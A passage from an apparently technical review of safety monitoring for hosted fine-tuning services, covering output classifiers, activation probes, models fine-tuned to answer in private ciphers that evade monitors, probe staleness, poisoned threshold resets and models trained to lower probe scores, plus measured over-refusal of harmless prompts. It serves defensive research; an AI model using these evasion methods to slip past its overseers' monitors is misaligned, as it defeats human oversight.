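Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, come closer to testing policy B. They used Llama Guard to filter the replies of a Llama-3.1-8B model without safety training. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, the refusal rate rose from 17.5% to 99.4%. But the system also refused 34.6% of the harmless prompts in one test and 39% in another, up from 11% and 10%. They also studied medical, financial and math models that fine-tuning had made less likely to refuse harmful requests, but their main comparison with Llama Guard used only the untuned model.

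A prompt filter gave similar results in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026). It reduced the share of harmful prompts that a model answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous from 1.2% to 10.8%. A classifier can therefore block most plainly worded harmful requests that a model fails to refuse, if the provider accepts more mistakes on borderline requests. The false-alarm rates in both studies would be lower on normal traffic, because the test prompts were chosen to be difficult.

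### When the request is worded softly

Real users don't always ask in plain words. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, worded 647 harmful requests in three ways (indirectly, directly and bluntly) without changing their purpose. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then ran the monitors on requests to Gemma-4-31B, a Google model with its refusals intact.

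The last row below gives the share of requests that Gemma did not answer in any of eight attempts.

| | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Flagged by Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| Flagged by WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| Flagged by gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |
| Flagged by a linear probe on Gemma | 43% | 79% | 94% |
| Not answered by Gemma | 47% | 89% | 98% |

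If a fine-tuned model refused nothing, the flag rate would be the share of harmful requests that the monitor stopped. On direct and blunt requests, the best monitors did about as well as Gemma's refusals. On indirect requests, two classifiers did better than Gemma, but the better one still let 41% through. A provider that preserved all of Gemma's refusals during fine-tuning would therefore have much the same weakness to indirect requests.

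The comparison somewhat disadvantages Gemma, since a single answer in eight attempts counted against it. It also covers only monitors that read the request. Karne did not test an output classifier, which might do better on indirect requests because a detailed answer can reveal a purpose the question left unstated.

Standard tests can make a monitor look more useful than it is. Every monitor in the study caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. For a given wording, the text classifiers' catch rate was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high on the refused requests. If the model's refusals are intact, many of those catches add nothing, since it would have refused anyway. The same monitor is worth more under policy B, because every catch counts when a model has lost all its refusals.

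### Updating a classifier without annoying customers

Karne also shows how a provider can improve a monitor without changing the models it protects. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on all three wordings, along with matching harmless requests, raised its detection rate from 24% to 89% on requests that Gemma answered. Under policy A, by contrast, a better training method helps only future jobs, unless the provider also repairs or retrains the models already in service.

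The harmless examples mattered because, when Karne trained the classifier only on more harmful requests, it caught more harm but also flagged more harmless text. An update can therefore disrupt customers who have changed nothing. The insurer might test its model in March and find in June that a new classifier blocks letters the model used to sort. The update also comes too late to stop any harmful answers that the old classifier let through.

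Specialist customers are the most likely to suffer from false alarms. Kramár and colleagues point out that requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble requests for help with legitimate security work. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did. The insurer could have similar problems, since people write to it about arson, poisonings and suicides.

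A low average block rate can hide heavy losses for a few customers. If a monitor blocks 0.05% of all harmless requests, every customer might lose 1 request in 2,000, or 1 customer in 200 might lose a tenth of its requests while the others lose none. A customer losing a tenth of its requests would probably leave, even though the provider's average looks excellent.

A provider can relax the monitor for customers with a good reason, as OpenAI does with a special access program for life scientists. A malicious customer may invent a reason, so the provider has to check who is asking. The provider can also run the monitor on the customer's training file before the model goes into service. If the monitor flags 8% of the insurer's past letters, the provider can expect it to interrupt roughly the same share of the insurer's future work. The provider still has to read some of the flagged letters to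 see whether they are false alarms.

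## Encoded outputs

A malicious customer can fine-tune a hosted model to use a private code, ask a harmful question in that code and receive an encoded output, a reply that hides its harmful meaning. The customer can decode the reply on their own computer, but the text looks like gibberish or innocent prose, so an output classifier detects nothing to block.

Encoded outputs are the hardest case for policy B, which depends on a monitor recognizing harm. Someone attacking an ordinary model can use only disguises that the model can already interpret, and the provider can train a classifier on the same disguises. A customer who fine-tunes the model can invent a code after the provider has finished the classifier, and teach it only to the model.

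An average detection rate can hide a monitor's failure to catch encoded requests. If one customer sends 20 of 1,000 harmful requests in a private code, a monitor that catches 95% of the 980 plain requests and none of the encoded ones still has a true-positive rate of 93.1%, even though it provides no protection against that customer.

The insurer's users pose much less of this risk. They can try well-known codes, but the insurer never taught its model a private one.

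### How far filters can go in theory

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no practical prompt filter works for some models. In one theorem, the user and the model share a secret key that the filter lacks, and no filter that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the prompt's length) can tell the harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse.

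Ball and colleagues' main theorem doesn't require a shared key, but it covers only filters that run much faster than the model. Most classifiers that a provider could practically run on every request are that fast. The researchers conclude that filters with no access to a model's internals cannot make it safe.

The theorems show that such models exist, but not that a customer could make one through a fine-tuning service. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs are contrived. Real models also handle strong encryption poorly. Youstra and colleagues tried two of the more secure codes and dropped them because the fine-tuned model could not produce harmful answers in either. A provider also holds the file from which the model learned the code, which the filter in the theorem does not have.

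Existing classifiers fail well before they reach the theoretical limit. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, 100 harmful requests in 19 encodings. Neither classifier blocked more than 2 of the 100 when the encoding was a true cipher. The researchers also found little sign that the classifiers flag text just because it is encoded.

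In the same study, the researchers tested whether the classifiers could read the text they let through. More training on safety labels might help a classifier that reads the harm and still answers "safe", but it will not help one that cannot read the code. With one light disguise, the researchers found that classifiers read the harm and still answered "safe" in 7 or 8 of every 100 prompts. They could not measure this reliably for true ciphers, so the cause of those failures remains unknown.

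### The CIFR benchmark

In August 2025, Youstra and colleagues published the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark, or CIFR, to compare defenses against this attack. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each of the benchmark's datasets. Seven of the resulting models answer harmful requests in a code. They trained others on benign data, which was general chat, protein questions or a stronger model's answers. The benchmark includes these benign models to test whether a monitor wrongly blocks them, because a monitor that blocks everything would catch every attack.

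The benchmark compares four monitors:

- OpenAI's moderation model, a standard classifier for harmful text
- a 2024 Claude Sonnet model, with instructions to watch for coded messages
- the fine-tuned model itself, with similar instructions
- a linear activation probe that reads the fine-tuned model's state at the end of the request

Youstra and colleagues trained the probe on states from several fine-tuned models, including four that had learned codes. They held out three other codes for testing, two of them new variants of familiar types and one of a new type. In the table, "scrambled" codes produce gibberish, and "readable" codes produce text that looks like ordinary writing.

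| Code | Moderation model | Claude | Fine-tuned model itself | Probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three scrambled codes from the probe's training | 0% | 100% | 99.7% to 99.9% | 100% |
| Readable code from the probe's training | 0% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Scrambled code, new variant | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Readable code, new variant | 0.2% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| Scrambled code, new type | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

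An attacker needs only one code that works, so a monitor's worst score matters more than its average. Claude caught about 90% of encoded requests on average but fewer than half in the code where it did worst. The probe caught at least 96.8% in every code. On the benign models, the probe's accuracy was at least 99.6%, while Claude's fell as low as 83.0% and the moderation model's as low as 65.9%.

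The fine-tuned model judged its own requests fairly well, presumably because it had learned the codes, but it is an untrusted monitor, so the customer could still sabotage it.

Every encoded request in CIFR is harmful, which is an important gap. Youstra and colleagues chose not to define harmless use of a code-trained model. A monitor could therefore get a perfect score on the scrambled codes by flagging all gibberish. Claude's results fit that strategy, and it had instructions to mark anything doubtful as unsafe. The probe could similarly have learned to treat any sign of a code as a sign of harm.

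Encoding its answers can make a model less capable, but perhaps not enough to make it harmless. In tests by Youstra and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B reasoned poorly in encoded text, but the gap between encoded and plain answers was smaller in larger models. *Trojan-Speak* (March 2026) reports that fine-tuning can defeat even strong classifiers without the usual loss of ability.

### Why a probe can detect what a text classifier misses

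To answer an encoded question, the model must decode it, so the question's meaning must be represented somewhere in the model's internal states even though it doesn't appear in the text. A separate classifier receives the same text but has not learned to decode it.

An experiment conducted with Anthropic researchers supports this explanation. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of probe on an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using conversations about biological weapons. They then encoded the users' text in five codes. Before the model had learned a code, the probes did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.67. After they fine-tuned the model on the code, the same probes scored 0.96 to 0.99 without retraining. The best probe scored 0.999 on plain text.

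The probes and the encoded text were the same both times, so the improvement must come from the model's new ability to read the code. The probes' training included attacks with disguised outputs, though not these five codes, so the probes may have learned to treat some kinds of disguise as suspicious. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the CIFR probe relied on that shortcut.

It is less clear how much training on disguised text a probe needs. In CIFR, a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on codes outside its training data. Adding one type of code to the training data improved it greatly, and each further type added a small gain. The probes in He et al. did well on five codes that were not in their training data, but the other disguises in that data may have helped.

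Differences in design could matter too. Their probes use many tokens and every layer of the model, while the CIFR probe uses one token at one layer. The studies also used different measures, AUROC in theirs and accuracy in CIFR. If a code raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but a threshold chosen on plain text would start flagging harmless requests, which would show up in CIFR's accuracy figures.

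Youstra and colleagues also tested how widely the signal of harm is spread through the model's states. They trained a probe, removed the direction it relied on from every state, and trained another probe on what was left. If û is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, each state h becomes

h − (h·û)û.

For example, if h = (3, 4) and û = (1, 0), the new state is (0, 4). They did this 500 times. The first 100 probes all separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly, and later ones did better than chance until about the 300th.

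This suggests that an attacker could not hide the harm by suppressing a single direction. But Youstra and colleagues also warn that any one probe might miss harm that shows up in other directions. The number may also overstate how widely harm itself is represented, because encoded harmful requests differ from plain harmless ones in many ways besides harm, and some of the 100 probes may have picked up those other differences.

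The CIFR probe reads the request, so it might miss a model that answers an innocent-looking question with a harmful encoded reply. In principle, a probe could also read the model's internal states as it writes the reply, because the model has to represent a meaning to encode it. Neither study tested probes against an attacker who knew about them and trained the model to evade them.

### Refusing text that nobody can read

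A provider could block any request or reply it cannot read. This would stop many ciphers, even ones a monitor cannot decode. It would also block harmless unreadable text, so the disruption to customers depends on how much of it they send. Tests that use only harmful requests do not measure this disruption.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this downside in four small open models. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, first in plain text and then with the characters disguised. These were ordinary models that did the refusing themselves, without a separate monitor.

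| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% refused | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% refused | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% refused | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% refused | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused harmless disguised requests as often as harmful ones, so it was no longer distinguishing between them. Testing only harmful requests would miss this, because all four models look about equally safe on those. With a second disguise, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, while Qwen refused 86% and 9%. The drawbacks of a policy on unreadable text therefore depend on both the model and the code used to disguise the request.

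The researchers wrapped each disguised request in a message saying it was encoded, and this message, not unreadable characters, caused some of the refusals. In two of the four models, it made them unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the text inside it was plain. A provider that tests a blocking rule should therefore include harmless text that merely mentions a code.

Some legitimate customers send text that looks like gibberish, such as programmers who paste in encoded files and biologists who send protein sequences. A rule that suits the insurer could make the service useless to these customers, so the provider could set a different rule for each task. The insurer's model should return only a category and a short reason, so the provider could block any other kind of reply and lose almost nothing. A malicious customer would probably claim to be building a general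 assistant, which has no such narrow format.

Blocking gibberish also doesn't stop codes that read as ordinary prose. Claude had the most trouble with these codes in CIFR, even though it had instructions to look for hidden messages. If the provider tells the monitor to be more suspicious of ordinary prose, the monitor will block more ordinary customers.

### Monitors that decode before judging

A monitor can also decode text before classifying it. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer in front of Llama Guard that reverses two well-known codes and translates foreign languages into English. It also fine-tunes Llama Guard to recognize common jailbreaks. The full system caught 92.1% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 57.7% for the original Llama Guard.

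Most of that gain came from the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned classifier caught 91.7% without the decoding layer, while the original classifier with the decoding layer caught only about 76%. The decoder also works only on codes its designers listed in advance, which won't include a private code.

Decoding can also increase false alarms. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) studies defenses that recover text hidden in images and pass it to a safety classifier. The classifiers blocked none of the harmless images before recovery and 49% to 53% of them afterward. A classifier that cannot read a message finds nothing in it to flag, so its false-positive rate may rise once the message is decoded.

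A classifier may do better if it sees the request and the reply together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an output is harder to disguise when the classifier knows what the user asked. This should help when the request is in plain language and only the reply is encoded, but it helps much less when both are in the same private code.

The provider could decode a private code by going back to the training file. At least some of the time, the auditing agent described earlier caught jobs that taught codes. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to search for a written instruction that captures what a training file would teach a model. With Gemma-4-31B and one encoded file, the method recovered an instruction to give malicious answers and help with illegal requests. Another recovered instruction, which described a scheme for replacing words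 and told the model to avoid harmful information, would have pointed an investigator to the code but not to its purpose.

The model's own answers can also reveal some of this. Shenoy and colleagues attached the self-reporting add-on to their nine models trained on codes and asked them about their behavior. Depending on the model, 7% to 28% of the answers revealed that it complied with harmful requests. None of the models named its code. The researchers think this is because the names appeared only in the users' messages during training, and the models learned to imitate only the replies.

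### Limits on who may fine-tune

Because this attack requires control of the training job, a provider can reduce the risk by limiting who can fine-tune and for what tasks. It could verify identities, give new customers a narrower set of permitted tasks, or offer fine-tuning only under contract, as Redwood Research suggested for powerful models. These measures are better suited to encoded outputs, which rarely happen by accident. They would do little about accidental safety erosion, since honest customers cause it too.

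A criminal could get around vetting by stealing a company's account, and an employee could misuse a legitimate one. Vetting would also make it harder for small firms and independent researchers to get access. But it can make a missed attack less useful. If the provider knows who the customer is and keeps records of suspicious conversations, it can decode them later with the fine-tuned model's help and hold someone responsible. Some fine-tuning services promise not to keep customer data, so they couldn't do this.

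### Training-time defenses and encoded data

There is little direct evidence that safer training works better than monitoring against encoded outputs. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier attack on GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Encoded training data got past safety examples mixed into the customer's file, as well as data screening, tests of the finished model and output classifiers.

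The failure of mixed-in safety examples is consistent with earlier work, cited in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, showing that safety training generalizes less well than ability. A model can learn to refuse a question in English and still answer the same question in a code it has just learned, because none of its refusal examples were in that code.

Published tests of newer defenses do not seem to cover encoded text. In the closest test, reported in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed harmful questions and answers inside harmless training examples. Safety classifiers then detected far fewer of the examples. Their defense adjusts the influence of individual tokens during training, so it does not have to accept or reject whole examples. However, the harmful text in this attack is not in a cipher.

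Defenses that rely on detecting harmful data are likely to do badly. For instance, adaptive regularization can use a probe on the original model to decide how strongly to restrain training on each batch. The original model has not learned the customer's code, and He and colleagues found that probes on such a model perform close to chance. The probe would probably give encoded batches low risk scores, so the defense would weaken when the provider most needed it. Antibody's example weights have the same problem.

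A defense has a better chance if it does not need to identify harmful examples. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) presents one for models that write code. Before seeing the customer's data, the provider prepares its own safety prompts and a standard refusal, then trains the model on them together with that data. This is meant to work even if all of the customer's data is harmful. But if the safety prompts are in plain language, the model may learn to keep refusing only plain-language requests.

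A strong fixed penalty for moving away from the original model would not depend on reading the data either. It would make the code harder to learn, because the original model would not answer encoded questions sensibly, but it would also make it harder for honest customers to teach a model an unfamiliar notation or a rare language. To learn whether the tradeoff is worthwhile, a provider would have to test the penalty on harmful codes and on harmless fine-tuning jobs that look like them.

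## Monitors that read a model whose weights have changed

An activation probe can work even when the model writes in a private code, but the customer's training also changes the internal states that the probe reads. When a monitor becomes less accurate because the model it reads has changed, the problem is called monitor staleness.

The probe computes its score from w·h + b, where h is the model's internal state. The provider fits w and b on the original model and then picks a threshold. Fine-tuning changes h but not w, b or the threshold. For example, the small probe from earlier has w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. If a harmless claims letter produces the state (0.2, 0.5, 0.4) in the original model, the probe gives it a 29% probability of harm. If the same letter produces (0.8, 0.3, 0.4) in the insurer's fine-tuned model, the probability rises to 62%, and a probe with a threshold of 0.5 flags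 it.

A text classifier reads the letter itself, so the change in h doesn't affect its score. A provider can therefore use one text classifier for thousands of customer models, but it can't assume that one probe will work on all of them.

### How often fine-tuning makes probes stale

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then changed the models by either LoRA fine-tuning or quantization and ran the same probes again. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model takes fewer computing resources to run. The study covers 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, change, layer and training sample for the probe.

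| Change to the model | Cells | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quantization, all methods | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept as an add-on | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

No single quantization method caused a drop of 0.05 in more than 3.3% of cells. Merging the LoRA add-on into the weights made almost no difference, so a provider can't avoid staleness by keeping the add-on separate.

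The 720 cells for separate LoRA add-ons come from only six fine-tuning jobs, three on each model, so 43% is a rough guide to the effect of other customers' jobs. Duan also counted probes at six depths in each model, but a provider would probably deploy only the best one.

The type of monitor mattered a lot. One probe looked for harmful requests and another for personal information. A third looked for high-stakes situations, using artificial examples built from templates. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separated unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound similar, such as a question about killing a computer process.

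| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe requests among similar safe ones | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

These percentages understate the problem for fine-tuned models, because a third of each monitor's cells come from quantized models, which rarely caused a drop. For fine-tuned models alone, the first column of drops works out to between 82% and 86% for personal information and between 50% and 54% for harmful requests. The personal-information probe may have done worst partly because one of the three LoRA jobs taught the model to remove personal details, which changed the behavior that the probe reads.

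Duan then trained new probes on the changed models. In a sample of 42 cells, these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the models still represented the difference between the two kinds of prompt, but the old probe no longer detected the difference well. In a test of 12 cells, probes that read the model's replies lost 0.082 AUROC, while probes that read the prompt lost 0.030. This is a problem for policy B because some harm appears only in the reply.

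### A threshold can fail while AUROC stays the same

Suppose the probe's scores for harmless letters follow a normal distribution and the provider sets the threshold to flag the highest 1%. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless score. If fine-tuning raises every score by s standard deviations, the distance shrinks to 2.33 − s, and

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 − s),

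where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. With s = 1.3, the distance is 1.03 and the probe flags about 15% of harmless letters.

The table assumes that harmful requests have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and that the threshold originally catches 40% of them.

| Shift in every score, in standard deviations | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | AUROC |
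|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1.0 | 0.04% | 11% | 0.93 |
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 23% | 0.93 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 40% | 0.93 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 60% | 0.93 |
| +1.0 | 9.2% | 77% | 0.93 |
| +1.3 | 15.2% | 85% | 0.93 |

AUROC stays at 0.93 because the shift doesn't change the order of the scores.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured a case much like the last row. They trained a probe on Mistral-7B v0.1, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions, and set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The probe flagged 1.01% of them on the base model, but the same probe and threshold flagged 15.12% on the instruction-following version. The true-positive rate rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

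That was the largest rise in 18 tests on 16 public model updates. Nine of the tests covered changes from a base model to its instruction-following version or to a newer base model, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine covered later releases and training stages, and the rate at least doubled in two of them and fell by more than half in one. Under Duan's AUROC criteria, the probe would not have counted as stale in any of the 18 tests.

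The one large fall is more dangerous than the rises. Between two releases of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. The insurer will complain if a provider's monitor suddenly blocks 15% of its letters, but if the monitor misses half of the harmful requests it used to catch, the insurer will see fewer interruptions and have no reason to complain.

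These public updates don't closely resemble a customer's fine-tuning job. Turning a base model into a chat model takes much more training than teaching one to sort letters, and some of the updates also changed the model's settings or the prompt format. Shire and Kim therefore fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 themselves with LoRA. After training on Alpaca, the dataset of everyday instructions used in several earlier experiments, the false-positive rate was off its 1% target by an average factor of 1.4 to 1.6 across layers, an error that a provider might not notice.

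Fine-tuning can also spread the scores out, so a uniform shift doesn't explain every case. If the average stays the same and the standard deviation grows by 20%, a threshold that flagged 1% flags about 2.6%. On the later public releases, Shire and Kim compared the measured change in the false-positive rate with the change calculated from the new average and spread. The two agreed within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cells, compared with 73.0% when the calculation used the average alone.

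### Resetting the threshold and realigning the states

The simplest repair is to reset the threshold. The provider keeps 1,000 harmless prompts, runs them through the fine-tuned model and picks the score that flags 1% of them. In the nine tests that started from base models, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It needs no new labels or changes to the probe, but it cannot improve how the probe ranks prompts. In the Mistral case, the true-positive rate after the reset was 35.1%, a little below the original 39.6%.

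The stored prompts have to be trustworthy. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the provider allows ten of them to score at or above the threshold. If someone slips in ten harmful prompts with very high scores, they fill all ten places, and the new threshold is set above every harmless prompt. When Shire and Kim tried this, the reset probe caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. A provider should therefore not reset the threshold on a customer's training file unless someone has read the examples used for the reset.

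Realignment adjusts the fine-tuned model's hidden states instead of the probe's threshold. The provider runs the same unlabeled prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, then fits a map A that brings each fine-tuned state h close to the original model's state for the same prompt. The provider then applies the old probe to A·h rather than h. A hosted provider can do this for any customer because it has both models.

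In Duan's repair experiment, 111 of 216 cells were stale enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of them. A cell counted as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or rose back above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass by returning to 0.71, but the actual recoveries were much better. The personal-information probes returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and the harmful-request probes ended slightly above where they began.

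Shire and Kim tested a general linear map and a map that could only rotate or reflect the states. Both preserved AUROC in every case. But across 27 sets of tests, which covered public updates and their own fine-tunes, the false-positive rate at the old threshold was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 with the general map and in 13 with the second map.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Duan asked whether realignment restores a probe's ranking once it has deteriorated. Shire and Kim asked whether the old threshold would flag the right share of harmless prompts. The ranking in their tests had barely deteriorated, so realignment had little to restore. Realignment can put harmful requests back above harmless ones and still leave all the scores too high or too low for the old threshold. A provider that realigns a probe should measure its false-positive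 rate afterward and expect to reset the threshold.

It is less clear why AUROC fell so much more in Duan's study than in Shire and Kim's. The median drop after LoRA training was 0.037 in the first and about 0.009 in the second. The studies used different models, datasets and training jobs, and Shire and Kim say they can't tell which difference is responsible. Duan's probes also read only the last token of a prompt, while Shire and Kim's averaged over the tokens, which may be steadier.

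In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) try to avoid the problem by changing what the probe reads. They run a few hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors, through the model and describe each new prompt by the angles between its state and the anchors' states. If fine-tuning rotated every state in the same way, the angles, and so the probe's output, would stay the same. After LoRA training on refusals, these probes kept more of their AUROC than standard ones. The provider still has to run the anchors through each customer's model. Bakker and Louizos also found that moving a probe between different models reduced detection at a low false-positive rate more than AUROC suggested.

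### When safety training disturbs the monitor

Shire and Kim also ran LoRA jobs on two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless, using the same model and numbers of training steps as for Alpaca. The false-positive rate was off target by an average factor of about 5 to 10 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 6 to 14 for HH-harmless. PKU-SafeRLHF gives the cleaner comparison because the HH-harmless data contained some of the test prompts. For all three datasets, the error was largest after just 25 steps, so a provider can't exempt short jobs from checking.

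A probe responds only to movement along its own direction, w. After 25 steps, the average state of a harmless prompt had moved 29 units with Alpaca and 51 with PKU-SafeRLHF, measured relative to the normal variation in each number of the state. The cosine of the angle between this movement and w was about −0.001 for Alpaca and 0.041 for PKU-SafeRLHF. Multiplying each distance by its cosine gives the movement along w, which is close to zero for Alpaca and about 2.1 units toward the harmful side for PKU-SafeRLHF. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training pushing harmless prompts toward the probe's harmful side, but they don't claim to have proven the cause.

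If the same thing happens on a provider's service, policy A can interfere with policy B. If the provider mixes refusal examples into the insurer's file to preserve the model's refusals, the probe may start flagging ordinary letters, and the insurer would see more interruptions. Duan's results partly support this. In the repair experiment, the harmful-request probe went stale mainly after safety-oriented tuning and held up well after privacy tuning. However, the probe that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones stayed fairly stable even after safety tuning.

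This is weak evidence for a conflict between the policies. Shire and Kim trained each version once, using only safety data, on a base model that had not been through safety training. A provider would usually add a smaller share of refusals to a model that already refuses. Neither study tested Antibody or adaptive regularization. The penalty in adaptive regularization keeps the model's token probabilities close to the original's, but it may not keep a probe accurate because it does not constrain the internal states that the probe reads.

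A provider that hardens its models before any fine-tuning job can avoid part of the problem by training the probe on the hardened version. Defenses that act during or after the job are harder to account for, because they may change the model's internal states differently for each customer.

Safety training can also make a probe miss harm, especially if the provider uses the probe's score as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a model trained to lower its score on a fixed probe. The scores of both harmful and harmless replies fell until the average harmful reply was below the probe's boundary. A newly trained probe would still have told the two kinds apart, so a provider that trains against a probe should fit a new one for monitoring.

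### Evidence that probes can survive

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes can keep their AUROC through much heavier training than most customers would pay for. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each model and to a distilled version that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

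The probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on new examples from XSTest, the collection used for training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, a separate collection. Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°.

A rotation that large should weaken a probe only slightly. In a simple model with two round clouds of points, the probe keeps a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 87% for 30°. If the clouds were originally 2 standard deviations apart, the separation along the probe's direction would fall to about 1.73, and AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.89. The probes on the distilled models did better than this calculation predicts, keeping 88% to 98% of the available separation, probably because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their scores.

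The test material may explain some of the contrast with Duan's results. Duan's most stable monitor also used XSTest prompts, so the two studies agree where they overlap most. Tsatsos also selected a good layer for each probe instead of averaging over several. But XSTest probes can still degrade. Shire and Kim report that standard probes in Bakker and Louizos's experiments lost 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC, averaged over layers, after training on only 256 or 512 refusal examples. The amount of training is evidently a poor guide to whether a probe will still work.

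The thresholds held up less well than the rankings. At the untuned default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions on the base models. The insurer's mail is full of fires, thefts and injuries, so the insurer could get many false alarms even if the average customer does not. Tsatsos recommends recalibrating the threshold on each new dataset.

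A customer might fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, a case the models above do not cover. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned six open models on 100 harmful examples, then applied probes trained on the original models. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, so the probes still usually ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. But at the threshold set before fine-tuning, accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of the 72 combinations.

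Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts helped unevenly, with accuracy then ranging from 45% to 97% on a set of 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. A monitor that flagged everything would score 67%. Lee and colleagues also found that base models without safety training separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as the safety-trained versions. This may explain why the distinction survives when fine-tuning removes refusals, since the model learned it before it learned to refuse.

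### What to recheck for each customer's model

Before relying on a probe to monitor the insurer's model, the provider would need to do the following:

1. Run a fixed set of harmless prompts through the fine-tuned model and count how many the probe flags at its current threshold. If the true rate is 1%, a set of 1,000 will produce between 4 and 16 flags about 95% of the time. This is enough to reveal a jump to 15%, but not to distinguish 1% from 1.5%.
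2. Repeat the count on examples of the customer's own kind of text, after someone has read them. A threshold that works for general chat may not work for letters about arson.
3. Run labeled harmful prompts from each category and measure the true-positive rate at the same threshold, including on harmful replies if the probe reads replies.
4. Calculate AUROC from the harmless and harmful scores. If it has held steady, reset the threshold. If it has fallen, realign or retrain the probe and then set a new threshold.
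5. Do all of this again after a further fine-tuning job, after any repair to the weights, and for each checkpoint that the customer can deploy.

The harmful prompts need to cover separate categories because an overall score can hide a gap in one of them. Shire and Kim trained models to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm at a time. For one of three categories, three of five attempts cut detection by at least 10 points without setting off checks on AUROC or on scores for harmless prompts. Testing with a private set of 47 to 99 harmful prompts per category caught all three of these attempts. However, they designed the private-set test after seeing the attacks. Their attacker also knew the probe and could write the training loss, which a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can't do.

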